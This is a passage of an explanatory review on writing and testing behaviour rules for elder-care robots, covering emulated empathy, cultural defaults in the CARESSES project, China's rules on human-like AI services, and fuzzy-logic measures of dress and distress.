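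Lim has also tried to give robots something closer to feeling. In her proposal, a low battery or an overheated motor stands in for hunger or discomfort, and the robot learns to connect these states with people's expressions by interacting with caregivers. Lim and Yalçin doubt that anyone should take this much further. Building a robot that can feel pain may amount to hurting it, and a machine that wants to end its pain could turn against the people causing it. A care home does not need such a robot, since emulated empathy can meet every requirement in the table of four forms.

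Designs with an explicit controller are easy to check because every response the robot might give to crying is written in the controller, where an engineer can read it. This also limits them, because the robot has no response to anything its designers left out.

### When a language model writes the speech

A large language model can turn what the person says directly into a reply, without a separate controller. Lim and Yalçin find the language impressive, but note that these models often lack the control and theoretical grounding of the earlier designs. Processing delays also make it hard for a robot to synchronise its speech and movements with the person.

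*Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) found that a language model understood spoken instructions much better than a program that matched keywords. It reports 90 trials, with nine instructions repeated ten times each. To succeed, the robot had to choose the right action and physically carry it out. The language model succeeded in 84 trials and the keyword program in 44. Both did well on explicit commands, but the keyword program failed completely on indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty". When the speaker changed her mind over several turns, the language model succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the keyword program 46.7 per cent.

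This matters during dressing because people seldom phrase a refusal as a command. A resident may say "I can't be doing with this today", and a program that responds only to "stop" would carry on. The language model's few errors came from ambiguous phrases, which it matched to plausible actions outside the protocol. A resident who says "Oh, just get on with it" through tears could be agreeing or despairing. The trigger rule should therefore require a clear answer to a direct question before the robot moves the sleeve again.

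The trials measured what the robot did, but its tone is harder to measure. *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025) describes a small study of robots whose model turns speech directly into speech. Participants felt that the robot listened actively and adapted what it said, although its replies followed a rigid and generic pattern. They thought the voice suited well-being support in general, but reported that it did not change its tone or emotional expression to fit the conversation. They also felt that the robot's movements were not well synchronised with the talk.

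*Interactive Communication* (2025), a cross-disciplinary review, argues more broadly that a technically accurate reply can seem socially inappropriate if the voice, facial expression, timing or gaze does not match the situation. For example, "I'm so sorry, shall we stop?" is well worded, but would seem inappropriate if the robot said it in the same tone it uses to announce lunch.

A rule can specify what the robot does but not its tone, because the model words its reply afresh each time. The rule can require the robot to stop, ask about pain and offer a carer's help, and a tester can check a transcript for all three however the model phrases them. People have to listen to the reply to judge whether it sounded kind.

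A supplier can narrow the variation in a few ways. It can have a person record fixed sentences for the most delicate moments, which residents can approve in advance, though repetition may make them irritating. It can also use rules to select the act and a language model to generate the words. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) cites a pilot study of Grace, a voice assistant for older adults that combines rules with a language model. Finally, the supplier can filter the output, which can block "don't cry" but will not catch an overly casual delivery.

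The supplier can test the remaining variation by sampling. It could run the crying scene several hundred times and play a random selection of the replies to residents and carers. The robot would pass if they found at least 95 in 100 of those replies acceptable. The result would hold only for the version tested, because a model update can change how the robot speaks even if nobody has edited a rule.

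### The two IEEE standards

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has two documents on machines that imitate empathy. One of them, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014-2024), sets out guidance and actions for developing, deploying and decommissioning such systems ethically. Its working group includes any system that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and other affective states in this category. A dressing robot that stops when it hears sobbing fits that description, even if it has no face and does not express concern.

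Including decommissioning is sensible because a resident may grow attached to a companion robot. A supplier may write careful rules for how the robot responds if she cries while being dressed, but none for how to take the robot away.

IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), numbered IEEE 7014.1-2026, extends the first document to general-purpose AI products marketed in roles such as empathic partners, companions or assistants. MyStandards' *Standard IEEE 7014.1-2026* (2026), a reseller's listing, gives the standard's publication date as 12 June 2026. The scope depends partly on marketing, so it probably includes a companion robot that runs on general-purpose AI and is sold as a friend, but probably not a product that uses the same AI and is sold only as a dressing aid.

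By convention, IEEE standards use "shall" for mandatory requirements, and IEEE recommended practices use "should" for advice. A provision that requires the supplier to take a definite action, such as consulting users or documenting a risk, is testable because an auditor can ask for the records. The working group says the purpose of IEEE 7014 is to maximise human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse or exploitation, but this can't be tested until a project team decides what to measure. Both documents mainly support the fourth form of requirement, the duty on the design process, so the supplier still has to write specific rules for the robot's behaviour, such as the one about the sleeve.

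### Whether China's rules reach care robots

China has gone further and made some conduct of this kind a legal duty. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Chen reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), never mentions robots. But it defines the services by what they do and includes emotional care and companionship delivered by voice, so it appears to cover talking companion robots.

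A robot that only dresses people probably doesn't provide continuing emotional interaction. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treats continuity as the key distinction between a single customer service chat and long-term companionship. Comforting a crying resident once would hardly count as continuing emotional interaction. A dressing robot might qualify if it remembered that she had cried and asked her about it every morning.

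Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), another law firm's summary, suggests that services for internal use probably fall outside the Measures because they are not offered to the public. It is unclear how this would apply to a care home that runs a robot only for its own residents.

The Measures encourage providers to expand into companionship for older people, a use that an official also singled out, according to China Daily. *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, a notice on elder-care robots from China's industry and civil affairs ministries, lists emotional companionship among the uses for a pilot running from 2025 to 2027. The notice requires at least six months of trials, and home robots must be tested in at least 200 households.

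For a companion robot within their scope, the Measures contain duties that differ widely in how easily anyone could check them:

| Duty on the provider | Article | How somebody could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person | 18 | Look or listen for the notice |
| Remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use | 18 | Use a clock, after defining "continuous use" |
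| Stop promptly when the user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation | 19 | Ask the robot to stop, in many different wordings |
| Offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help when the provider finds extreme emotional swings | 13 | Stage the scene with an actor, after defining "extreme" |
| Step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life or health is clearly in danger | 13 | Stage an emergency and look for the call |
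| Give older users guidance on healthy use and prominent safety warnings | 15 | Inspect the materials and ask users whether they noticed them |
| Avoid indulging users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer | 8 | Follow users for months, with an agreed measure of dependence |

Even the two-hour reminder, which looks simplest, is read in different ways. Latham & Watkins list it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, while in the translated text it applies to anyone's continuous use. It also suits an app better than a robot, because a companion that sits in the corner all day and speaks now and then could count as being in continuous use all day or not at all.

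段 and colleagues point out that an elder-care companion robot with a realistic face combines emotional interaction, a human-like identity and physical action, and that no single set of rules covers all its ethical risks. They think a companion robot may need an expert ethics review because of its effect on people's emotions. They also cite China's separate standards for humanoid robots on matters such as collisions and emergency stops.

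The crying resident would need both kinds of rule. If her distress counted as extreme, Article 13 might require the provider to make the robot say something calming. But the article does not require the robot to let go of the sleeve, so the robot could comply while still pulling on her sore shoulder.

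## Specifying culturally appropriate behaviour

Townsend and colleagues label only one of their example rules for the dressing robot "cultural". Under this rule, the robot dresses the user in clothing item X when her cultural dress-preference type is A and her gender type is B, unless she advises otherwise.

Most of this is easy to check. A tester enters the two types, runs a dressing session and looks at what the person is wearing at the end. In a second session the person asks for something else, and the tester checks that the robot does not put X on her anyway.

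The rule assumes that each person has one type of dress, whatever the weather or occasion, and that this type depends partly on gender, which must be one of a fixed set. Somebody also has to enter each person's type. The robot would pass the same test whether a woman chose type A herself, according to her taste, or the supplier inferred it from her surname, which is a guess about people with names like hers.

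The exception has gaps too. The robot doesn't have to tell the user what it is about to put on her, so she may not find out until the sleeve is over her hand. Once she objects, the robot must drop X, but it doesn't have to offer an alternative or store her objection, so she may have to object every morning. Townsend and colleagues record gains for cultural sensitivity, social requirements and autonomy, and no losses, which seems too favourable.

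A better rule would have the robot show her the garment first, offer another if she declines, and begin with her choice the next day. To do this, the robot has to store its assumptions about a group separately from what it has learned about her.

### From nursing guidelines to a robot

CARESSES, a project funded by the European Union and Japan, built a system that does this for conversation and everyday help. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the project planned to customise three physically identical commercial robots for three cultures. It chose Pepper, a talking humanoid about four feet tall made by SoftBank Robotics, and the English, Indian and Japanese cultures.

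The customs came from transcultural nursing, a field that studies how culture affects care and teaches nurses to allow for it. According to *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019), experts in this field wrote guidelines for the robot and scenes showing how the guidelines apply in daily life. They worked from a model for training human carers, in which carers learn to notice how their own upbringing affects what they see, learn about other people's customs, and respond in a way that conveys respect. Because a robot has no upbringing, the experts decided in advance how it should interpret and respond to a person's words and gestures.

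In one scene Pepper meets Mrs Chakrabarti, an Indian Hindu woman. It recognises her sari and greets her with a namaste, palms together. It asks her full name and then calls her Purnima. She goes quiet and looks annoyed. According to the guidelines, it is offensive in India to call older people by their first names. Pepper notices her expression, calls her "Auntie" and apologises. When she gets up to pray, it offers to walk beside her to the table where she performs puja, a Hindu prayer ritual, because she has difficulty walking.

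In this scene, the greeting and "Auntie" are based on assumptions about Indian women, while the offer of a shoulder to lean on is based on a fact about this particular woman. The assumptions could easily be wrong for someone else in a sari. Joan, the retired professor who wants everyone to use her first name, would find it very odd if someone apologised for using it.

Engineers then turned the guidelines into a knowledge base. Its core is an ontology, a formal list of the things a robot may need to deal with and the relations between them. BioPortal, an online library of ontologies, hosts the CARESSES one. It supplies goals and actions to the software that plans the robot's behaviour, guides its conversation and stores what it learns about the user. It has three layers:

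- A shared vocabulary covers concepts from every culture the designers could include, so a robot in Leeds has an entry for the tatami mat even though few of its users will sleep on one.
- A national layer gives each concept a number for each culture. The number estimates how likely the habit or preference is in someone from that culture.
- A personal layer holds facts about the user. Relatives, carers and the user herself can add some of these before the robot starts, and the robot adds others later.

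The numbers affect the robot's behaviour as well as its small talk. Bruno and colleagues represent a greeting as a choice between a wave, a bow and a namaste, and the robot performs whichever has the highest number, which for a British user is the wave. The same method sets how close the robot stands. The robot also has a stored question, "Is it ok if I stand this close to you?", so that the user can change the distance.

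### From a group guess to Mrs Smith's breakfast

*Culturally-Competent Human-Robot Verbal Interaction* (Bruno, Menicatti and colleagues, 2018) uses the breakfast habits of a fictional Englishwoman, Dorothy Smith, as an example. The designers had no precise statistics on who eats what, so they used five levels: very low (0.05), low (0.1), medium (0.2), high (0.4) and very high (0.7).

| Breakfast item | Guess for an English person | Setting for Mrs Smith |
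|---|---|---|
| Ham | High, 0.4 | 0, because she doesn't eat it |
| Miso soup | Low, 0.1 | 1, because she does |

The robot gets from the middle column to the right-hand one in a few steps:

1. It looks for the most likely habit that it has not yet asked her about.
2. It checks whether a broader question should come first. Before it asks about green tea, for example, it has to know whether she drinks tea at breakfast, and before that whether she has breakfast at all.
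3. It asks the broadest question still open, and she answers.
4. It stores her answer in the personal layer and leaves the national guess as it was.
5. From then on it uses her answer in place of the guess.

So the robot stops asking Mrs Smith about ham but still asks the next English resident. Calling 0.4 "high" is a little misleading because, read as a probability, it means the robot's estimate is that most English people would say no to ham. That is fine for choosing a question, but it would be a poor reason to serve ham without asking.

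Because Pepper starts by asking about what is common in Mrs Smith's group, it leaves whatever is unusual about her until last. She might discuss toast, tea and cheese for a week before Pepper asks about miso soup. A daughter who knows about the soup can enter it at the start to avoid this delay.

The 2018 version of Pepper also learns only from direct answers to direct questions. The user often picks the answer from a short list such as yes, no, sometimes or never. Pepper sometimes invites the user to talk freely and waits until he has finished, but it doesn't analyse what he said. Bruno and colleagues made it this strict because the knowledge base needs reliable information. But people often correct others in passing, and Pepper wouldn't update its knowledge if Mrs Smith remarked during a chat about Christmas that she can't stand being called Dorothy.

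### When one answer changes other guesses

Asking about every habit separately takes a long time, so the 2019 system also uses one answer to update related guesses. It does this with a Bayesian network, which links probabilities so that new evidence about one thing changes the estimates for others. The user's national culture, which can be a mixture, is at the top of the network. For an Italian woman from Alto Adige, a largely German-speaking province in northern Italy, Bruno and colleagues suggest starting at 0.7 Italian, 0.3 German and 0 Japanese.

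They note that ham and cheese are both common at breakfast in Germany and both uncommon in Italy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the figure for each food is 0.7 for Germans and 0.05 for Italians. Before the woman has answered anything, the robot's guess that she eats cheese is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.245

She then says that she eats ham. Bayes' rule gives the new weight for German culture:

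(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.21 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 0.86

The weight for Italian culture falls to about 0.14, and the guess about cheese becomes

0.86 × 0.7 + 0.14 × 0.05 ≈ 0.61

One answer about ham has more than doubled the robot's probability estimate for cheese, which is reasonable. But the calculation goes through nationality, so it also changes every other estimate that differs between Germans and Italians. Bruno and colleagues mention Pentecost Monday, a Christian festival that is a public holiday in Germany but not in Italy. Her answer about ham also raises the estimated probability that she celebrates it.

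The zero for Japanese culture causes a different problem. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting weight by the evidence, so a weight of zero stays zero whatever she tells the robot. If she said that she eats miso soup and celebrates the Emperor's birthday, the robot would store both answers but never use them to guess at other Japanese habits. A designer who wants a default to stay open to revision should give every culture at least a small starting weight.

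To test the method, Bruno and colleagues put 122 questions about food, sport, holidays and behaviour towards other people to 124 Italian and 35 German volunteers online. They then simulated how many questions each version of the software would have needed to find the habits that each person had. Compared with asking in random order, the best versions found half of these habits with less than half the questions. Several details bear on whether national profiles are a good idea:

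- Starting with the wrong nationality did surprisingly little harm. Even when the software began by treating Italians and Germans as probably Japanese, it beat random order.
- Many of the Germans lived in Italy. For them, starting from Italian culture generally worked better than starting from their own nationality.
- National information helped a great deal with holidays and much less with sport.
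- Some versions skipped the narrower questions after a "no" to a broad one. People are inconsistent, so this missed at least one real habit for 65 per cent of the Italians and 74 per cent of the Germans.

The study measured speed, and its volunteers filled in a web form and never met a robot, so the results can't show whether anyone felt understood. Asking questions in random order is also a weak baseline, since a carer who wanted to know about breakfast would ask "What do you like for breakfast?" and could skip dozens of yes-or-no questions.

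### Does a national profile stereotype people?

Many people will object that nations contain many religions, classes, regions and generations, and that a robot starting from "Indian" or "English" may treat a resident as a representative of a nationality rather than as an individual. *Can Current Methods in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Make Robots Culturally Robust?* describes social robotics as overwhelmed by cultural stereotypes and questions whether current methods of representing knowledge can capture something as changeable as culture. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2021) also call the definitions of culture used in robotics problematic.

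Parts of CARESSES support the concern that culture-specific robot behaviour can rely on stereotypes. In one scene, Pepper steers a conversation with Mr Miller, an Englishman, towards the details of his old jobs on the grounds that the United Kingdom has a "pragmatic" outlook. Mr Miller had just told the robot that he had worked in manufacturing all his life, which was a much better reason to ask. In a demonstration with an actor playing Kabir, a man from Mumbai, Pepper offered early on to help him choose his clothes, a suggestion meant to suit Indian users, but he wasn't interested. The researchers based the figures for the 122 questions on their own reading of online documents about typical Italian, German and Japanese habits, and such documents are likely to contain stereotypes.

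Bruno and colleagues reply that stereotyping means assuming that what is true of most people is true of all, whereas a probability allows for the person who differs. They add that without a group-level guess, the robot needs a long and tedious set-up or works with reduced functions while it learns.

A seemingly stronger reply is that a robot can't avoid having defaults. It must greet people somehow, stand at some distance and speak at some volume, and if nobody chooses these for the resident, she gets whatever seemed normal to the programmers. A written national default at least lets someone see the assumption and challenge it. The Germans in Italy show why defaults should be open to revision, because their answers could move the software away from a profile that fitted them badly.

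This reply justifies having defaults, but not basing them on nationality. A person's religion, her own habits or the place she has lived for 40 years may be a better guide, and a care home can often find these out on the first day. Wrong guesses also differ in how much harm they do. Waving to someone who would rather have a nod does almost none, but serving pork to a Muslim resident or dressing a widow in a colour she would never wear is harmful even if the robot learns from it.

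### A resident who cannot easily correct the robot

The reply also depends on the person being able to answer. Mrs Patel, a hypothetical user, moved from Gujarat to Leicester at 20, has worn trousers since the 1970s and gave up praying long ago. She has lost most of her speech after a stroke. The robot has an Indian profile for her, so it brings a sari in the morning and suggests prayers in the afternoon.

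A robot with a fixed rule does this every day. A robot using the CARESSES method may do the same, because it asks Mrs Patel whether she would like to pray, gets no clear answer and keeps its guess. For her, a default that can be corrected in principle is no better than one that can't. A visitor who sees her sitting quietly in the sari may even take her silence for agreement.

Unreliable answers are harder still to handle. A resident with dementia might say "no" when the robot asks whether she has breakfast, and a version that skips the narrower questions would then never ask about tea. Another might say "yes" to everything out of politeness. Bruno and colleagues tested a softer scoring method that counts a plain yes as 0.8 and a plain no as 0.2. It worked about as well as skipping questions and didn't lose any habits. It would be the safer choice for residents like these, because one confused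 reply wouldn't confirm or rule out a habit.

CARESSES offers little evidence about such people. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the robot with care home residents in England and Japan, but admitted only those who had sufficient cognitive competence and could speak English or Japanese. Even for them, the robot relied on cultural assumptions in the first week and adjusted to their individual answers only in the second. That schedule suits an experiment, but in ordinary use a robot shouldn't take a week to change a default greeting that a resident dislikes.

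Mrs Patel needs other ways to be heard. Her daughter can tell the robot about the trousers, although a daughter who wishes her mother were more devout may also tell it about prayers. A carer can look at which clothes are worn out and which still have creases from the shop. Best of all, the robot or a carer can hold up two garments and let her point, which asks much less of her than a spoken question. A requirement might combine these:

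> The robot acts on a cultural default about clothing, food, worship, touch or forms of address only after the resident has confirmed it. If she cannot, a named person who knows her must confirm it first. Each setting shows who confirmed it and when. The resident can change any setting by a method she has been seen to use successfully. The robot follows the change the next time the matter comes up, and still follows it a week later.

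To test this, someone could help her change ten settings, by pointing if necessary, and check a week later how many the robot has kept. If she cannot change any of them, the robot is not open to correction for her, even if its manual describes it as correctable.

### Three designs compared

| | Fixed rules by group | Defaults that the person revises | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First morning | Brings what the group is supposed to wear | Brings the same, but asks whether it is right | Asks what she wants to wear |
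| Main benefit | Predictable, and simple to test | Works from the first day and improves | Does not guess about her |
| Main fault | Stays wrong for anyone who differs | Makes its first mistakes on a real person | Tires people with questions |
| What to test | Whether the action matches the table | Whether a correction takes effect and lasts | Whether it waits for an answer and remembers it |
| If she can't answer | Stays wrong | Stays wrong unless someone else steps in | Does nothing until someone else steps in |

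Townsend and colleagues' dress rule falls between the first two columns because the user can override it but the robot does not have to learn from her. CARESSES is in the second column.

Asking first is the most considerate approach when the choice is personal and a mistake would upset the resident, as with clothes, food, worship, touch and names. Asking all 122 questions would be a burden, taking about an hour at half a minute each, and few people want to discuss the volume, distance and greeting of a robot they have just met. Defaults suit these smaller matters because a wrong one does no harm and the resident can easily correct it, for example by asking the robot to move back. Fixed rules by group are hard to defend for anything an individual might reasonably want done differently.

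The two better designs can work together. The robot might wave and stand at a cautious distance by default, then ask what she would like to be called. Papadopoulos and colleagues did something similar in their trial, placing the robot within three feet of the resident, who could then specify how close she wanted it.

### Handing the guess to a language model

The CARESSES system uses techniques typical of its time, such as handwritten sentences, yes-or-no questions and keywords. *Culture-Aware Cloud Services for Autonomous* (2020) describes a later version that runs as cloud services for other robots and artificial agents but still relies on an ontology of concepts, cultural information and personal preferences. A designer today could instead tell a large language model that the resident is 84 and grew up in Gujarat, and let it choose a greeting.

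A language model would probably help most with correcting the robot's assumptions about the user. It handles indirect remarks much better than keyword matching does, so it could pick up Mrs Smith's remark "I can't stand being called Dorothy" during a chat about Christmas. It could also ask her an open question about breakfast and understand her answer. Both abilities would help her more than a longer list of English customs would.

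The loss is that nobody can read the assumptions. In the CARESSES ontology, an auditor can find the entry for ham and dispute the 0.4. A language model has no such entry, and its guess may shift with the wording of the prompt or with an update. Engineers would therefore have to measure its errors from outside, and at least three kinds matter here:

- **Unwarranted changes.** The tester runs the same scene many times, changing only the resident's name or country, and counts how often the robot's behaviour changes when it shouldn't. A request for a glass of water ought to get the same response whoever makes it.
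- **Lost corrections.** The resident asks for a different greeting or form of address, and the tester counts how often the robot slips back after an hour, a day and a week.
- **Overextended corrections.** The resident says that she likes sumo wrestling, and the tester checks whether the robot starts offering her green tea. In the CARESSES trial, the culturally competent version deliberately made leaps of this kind.

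A supplier can avoid many of these errors by keeping the personal layer outside the model. The language model would work out what the resident meant, and ordinary software would store "call her Joan" as a setting that she, her family and an auditor can see. The software would check each sentence against that setting before the robot spoke, so a tester could verify the form of address without relying on the model's memory.

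## Sensing whether a person is distressed, undressed or consenting

A robot has to work out from its cameras, its microphone and Joan's watch whether she is undressed, upset or willing to be dressed at this moment, because these facts can't be stored in advance the way her preferred name can. If the robot gets one of them wrong, a well-written rule will still produce the wrong action.

In SLEEC rules, a fact that the robot reads before applying a rule is called a measure. Room temperature is an easy measure because everyone agrees on how to read it, but "distressed", "undressed" and "consents" have no agreed sensor reading. Under the curtain rule, for example, the robot refuses to open the curtains while the user is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. Two engineers could build detectors that give different results for the same user, and each could claim to have followed the rule.

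### Scoring how dressed somebody is

Townsend and colleagues leave "undressed" undefined. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, suggest a definition based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. That suits clothing, because a woman in a blouse and no skirt is partly dressed. In their example, the user gives each kind of garment a score for how far it makes her feel dressed:

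| Garment | Score |
|---|---|
| Dress or gown | 1 |
| Nightgown or robe | 0.8 |
| Skirt, trousers or leggings | 0.5 |
| T-shirt, shirt or blouse | 0.4 |
| Socks, hat, belt or tie | 0.1 |
| Jewellery, sunglasses or watch | 0 |

Assadi and Inverardi call these scores possibilities rather than probabilities. In winter a woman is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress is enough on its own for her to count as dressed.

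The robot takes the highest score within each kind of garment, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. It adds these scores and counts her as dressed if the total reaches a threshold that she has also chosen, here 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers give 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so she counts as dressed. For somebody wearing only a hat and one sock, Assadi and Inverardi use slightly different scores, 0.11 and 0.12. These total 0.23, so that person counts as undressed.

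A nightgown alone reaches 0.8, so the robot would open the curtains for a woman wearing nothing else. She may want this, since the numbers come from her.

### An error in the printed algorithm

Assadi and Inverardi also print an algorithm for this decision, and it does not always agree with their formula. It makes as many passes through the list as there are garments, looking for the highest score each time. For the T-shirt and trousers it makes two:

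| Pass | Highest score | What the algorithm does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, the trousers | Adds the score and marks it as counted, but leaves it in the list | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, the trousers again | Finds that it has already counted this score, and removes it | 0.5 |

The algorithm then runs out of passes before it reaches the T-shirt. The total is still below 0.8, so the algorithm returns "undressed", although the formula gives 0.9.

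A wristwatch would fix this. The watch scores 0, but as a third item it allows a third pass, which finds the T-shirt and brings the total to 0.9. The user in Townsend and colleagues' example wears a smart watch, so her result could depend on whether the software counts it as clothing.

The algorithm also counts equal scores only once. If a woman gave tops and trousers 0.4 each, the formula would give 0.8 but the algorithm only 0.4. Both faults are easy to fix. The software should remove each score immediately after adding it, keep the kinds of garment separate, and accept a total equal to the threshold.

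Until someone fixes the software, the robot may refuse a fully dressed woman's request for daylight. Rereading the rule would not reveal why, because its wording is fine. An engineer would find the fault by testing the software on a dozen ordinary outfits.

### Who sets the scores

Letting users set the scores is the best feature of the method, since people differ about what counts as decent. But few people know whether a blouse should score 0.4 or 0.5. It would be easier to show users photographs of outfits, ask which they would wear with the curtains open, and have software calculate the scores from their answers.

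A robot that judges whether someone is dressed only by adding up points for each garment cannot represent every preference. For a woman who considers herself undressed without a headscarf, a long dress over trousers may score enough points to make up for the missing scarf. The robot needs a separate rule for her that only a headscarf can satisfy.

The method also starts from a list of what she is wearing, and Assadi and Inverardi do not specify how the robot obtains it. A camera could supply the list, but the robot would then have to look at her before knowing whether she should be seen. Even a correct list can mislead while she is dressing, because a dress still bunched around her neck is on the list and scores 1.

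For these reasons the measure should have a third value, "unknown". When the robot can't tell whether she is dressed, it can keep the curtains shut and ask her.

### Inferring distress from pulse and temperature

For distress, Assadi and Inverardi use the person's age, heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature. The software works in five steps:

1. It converts each reading into degrees of low, medium and high, and age into degrees of young, middle-aged and old. A pulse can be partly medium and partly high.
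2. It looks up a rule for each combination. If the person is old and the other three readings are high, for example, distress is high.
3. It gives each rule a weight equal to the degree of its worst-fitting condition. A rule that fits the pulse to degree 0.9 but the temperature only to 0.3 gets a weight of 0.3.
4. It averages the results, counting low distress as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8.
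5. It treats the person as highly distressed if the average is above 0.6.

In symbols, if rule *i* has result *D*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, the distress score is

*D*\* = Σ(*D*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ) ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ

Assadi and Inverardi give an example with a score of 0.635, which they interpret as high distress, but they don't show the arithmetic. If only the medium and high rules apply, their weights must be 55 per cent and 45 per cent, since 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. The robot opens the curtains even though the medium rules have more weight. By the same formula, the score passes 0.6 when the high rules have more than a third of the weight. A project team that wanted "highly distressed" to mean that the high rules have most of the weight would need a threshold of 0.65.

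Someone also has to write the rules, which means choosing one result for each combination of inputs. Four inputs with three levels each make 81 combinations, and each combination could have any of three results, so Assadi and Inverardi count up to 243 possible rules. People could reasonably disagree about many of the 81 choices. For example, a high pulse with normal temperature and blood pressure might mean that the person is afraid or has just walked back from the bathroom.

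Exertion would very probably be mistaken for distress, because it raises the pulse and blood pressure and none of the inputs records what the person has been doing. The heart-rate bands even seem to come from exercise advice. For a 40-year-old, the medium band runs from 90 to 153 beats a minute and the high band starts above 180. A common estimate of maximum heart rate, 220 minus age, gives 180 for that person, and 90 and 153 are 50 and 85 per cent of 180. A 40-year-old who sits sobbing with a pulse of 110 is therefore in the medium band, while one who has just sprinted for a bus may be close to the high band.

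Getting dressed is exertion for a frail woman. Fever is another problem because it raises both temperature and pulse, so an infection could lead the robot to open the curtains while she is undressed. The robot can also miss distress, since a person can be miserable with a steady pulse, and some common heart medicines slow the pulse. Assadi and Inverardi report no test on people that would show how often these errors happen. A supplier could reduce them by comparing each reading with the woman's resting values and using the watch to detect movement.

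Even a perfect distress detector would not identify the cause of the distress. Townsend and colleagues had in mind a user upset by the robot's refusal to open the curtains, but she may be upset because she has just noticed a man outside the window. Opening the curtains would then make her distress worse. The exception should therefore require her to repeat the request after the refusal.

### When most alarms are false

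Two figures describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of distressed moments that it catches, and specificity is the share of other moments in which it correctly stays silent. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and the user is highly distressed in 5 per cent of episodes. These numbers are invented, but they are not unkind to the detector. In 1,000 episodes:

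| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 per cent, are correct. The detector raises a false alarm in only one calm episode in ten, but calm episodes are 19 times as common as distressed ones.

Suppose each episode is a moment when an undressed woman asks for the curtains to be opened. The robot opens them 135 times. In 40 of those cases she is highly distressed, but in the other 95 she is not, and under the rule the robot should have protected her privacy. It also refuses a highly distressed woman in ten other cases. Relying on this detector makes sense only if refusing a distressed woman does at least 2.4 times as much harm as exposing a calm one (95 ÷ 40). The people who write the rule should decide whether it does, and the woman may have her own view.

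How common distress is matters as much as the quality of the detector:

| Share of episodes with high distress | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |

If a supplier tested the robot with actors, half of them pretending to be distressed, 89 per cent of its alarms would be right. With the same detector, that share would be far lower in a quiet home, where people are rarely distressed.

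For nine in ten alarms to be correct at the original 5 per cent, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.5 per cent. A second sensor could help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, requiring both to raise the alarm would leave 32 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so 77 per cent would be correct. But the robot would miss 18 of the 50 distressed episodes instead of ten. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a fever can both redden a face and raise a pulse.

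It is often easier to change what the robot does when an alarm goes off. 95 false alarms are a nuisance if the robot pauses and asks "Are you all right?", but they are intrusions if it opens the curtains. The rule about pausing can therefore use a low threshold for the distress score, while the rule about curtains can use a much higher one or have the robot only ask a question.

### Evidence from faces

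Townsend and colleagues' robot would use the user's face and speech, as well as the watch, to detect distress. To know how often the robot would be right, a supplier needs its sensitivity and specificity for the people it will serve, measured during activities like dressing. Recent studies of face-reading software don't provide these figures.

*Assessing Emotional Responses in People With Dementia Using Facial Assessment Software* (McCreedy, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from software called SOLO with people's own reports of their mood. The pilot study, in Rhode Island, included twelve people with mild or moderate dementia who lived in the community. They reported their mood using pictures of faces, and each person provided two to six of the 48 comparisons. The software's scores for well-being, happiness and stress had moderate positive correlations with their reports of good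 mood, happiness and worry.

The link between worry and stress is encouraging because it comes closest to what the curtain rule needs. But a correlation shows only that the two tend to rise together, not how many worried moments the software missed or how many false alarms it raised. The participants also rarely reported sadness or anger, so the study offers little evidence on either. McCreedy and colleagues suggest the more modest use of spotting good responses to activities and therapies.

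The pictures may be more useful to a robot than the software. A dressing robot with a touch screen could show a few faces and let the woman point to the one that matches how she feels, so the robot wouldn't have to guess. This would take a few seconds and would not suit someone with advanced dementia or in the middle of a crisis.

*AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia* describes a study that filmed 64 people as they responded to standard audio-visual material and measured how positive and how aroused their faces appeared. Models trained on these measurements distinguished people with dementia from healthy people with 73.6 per cent accuracy, and people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people with 76.0 per cent accuracy. These figures do not directly measure how well the software read feelings. Still, if faces respond differently in dementia,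 software trained on healthy faces may misread the residents who most need it. The difference could also lie in what people felt, and their faces alone cannot show which explanation is right.

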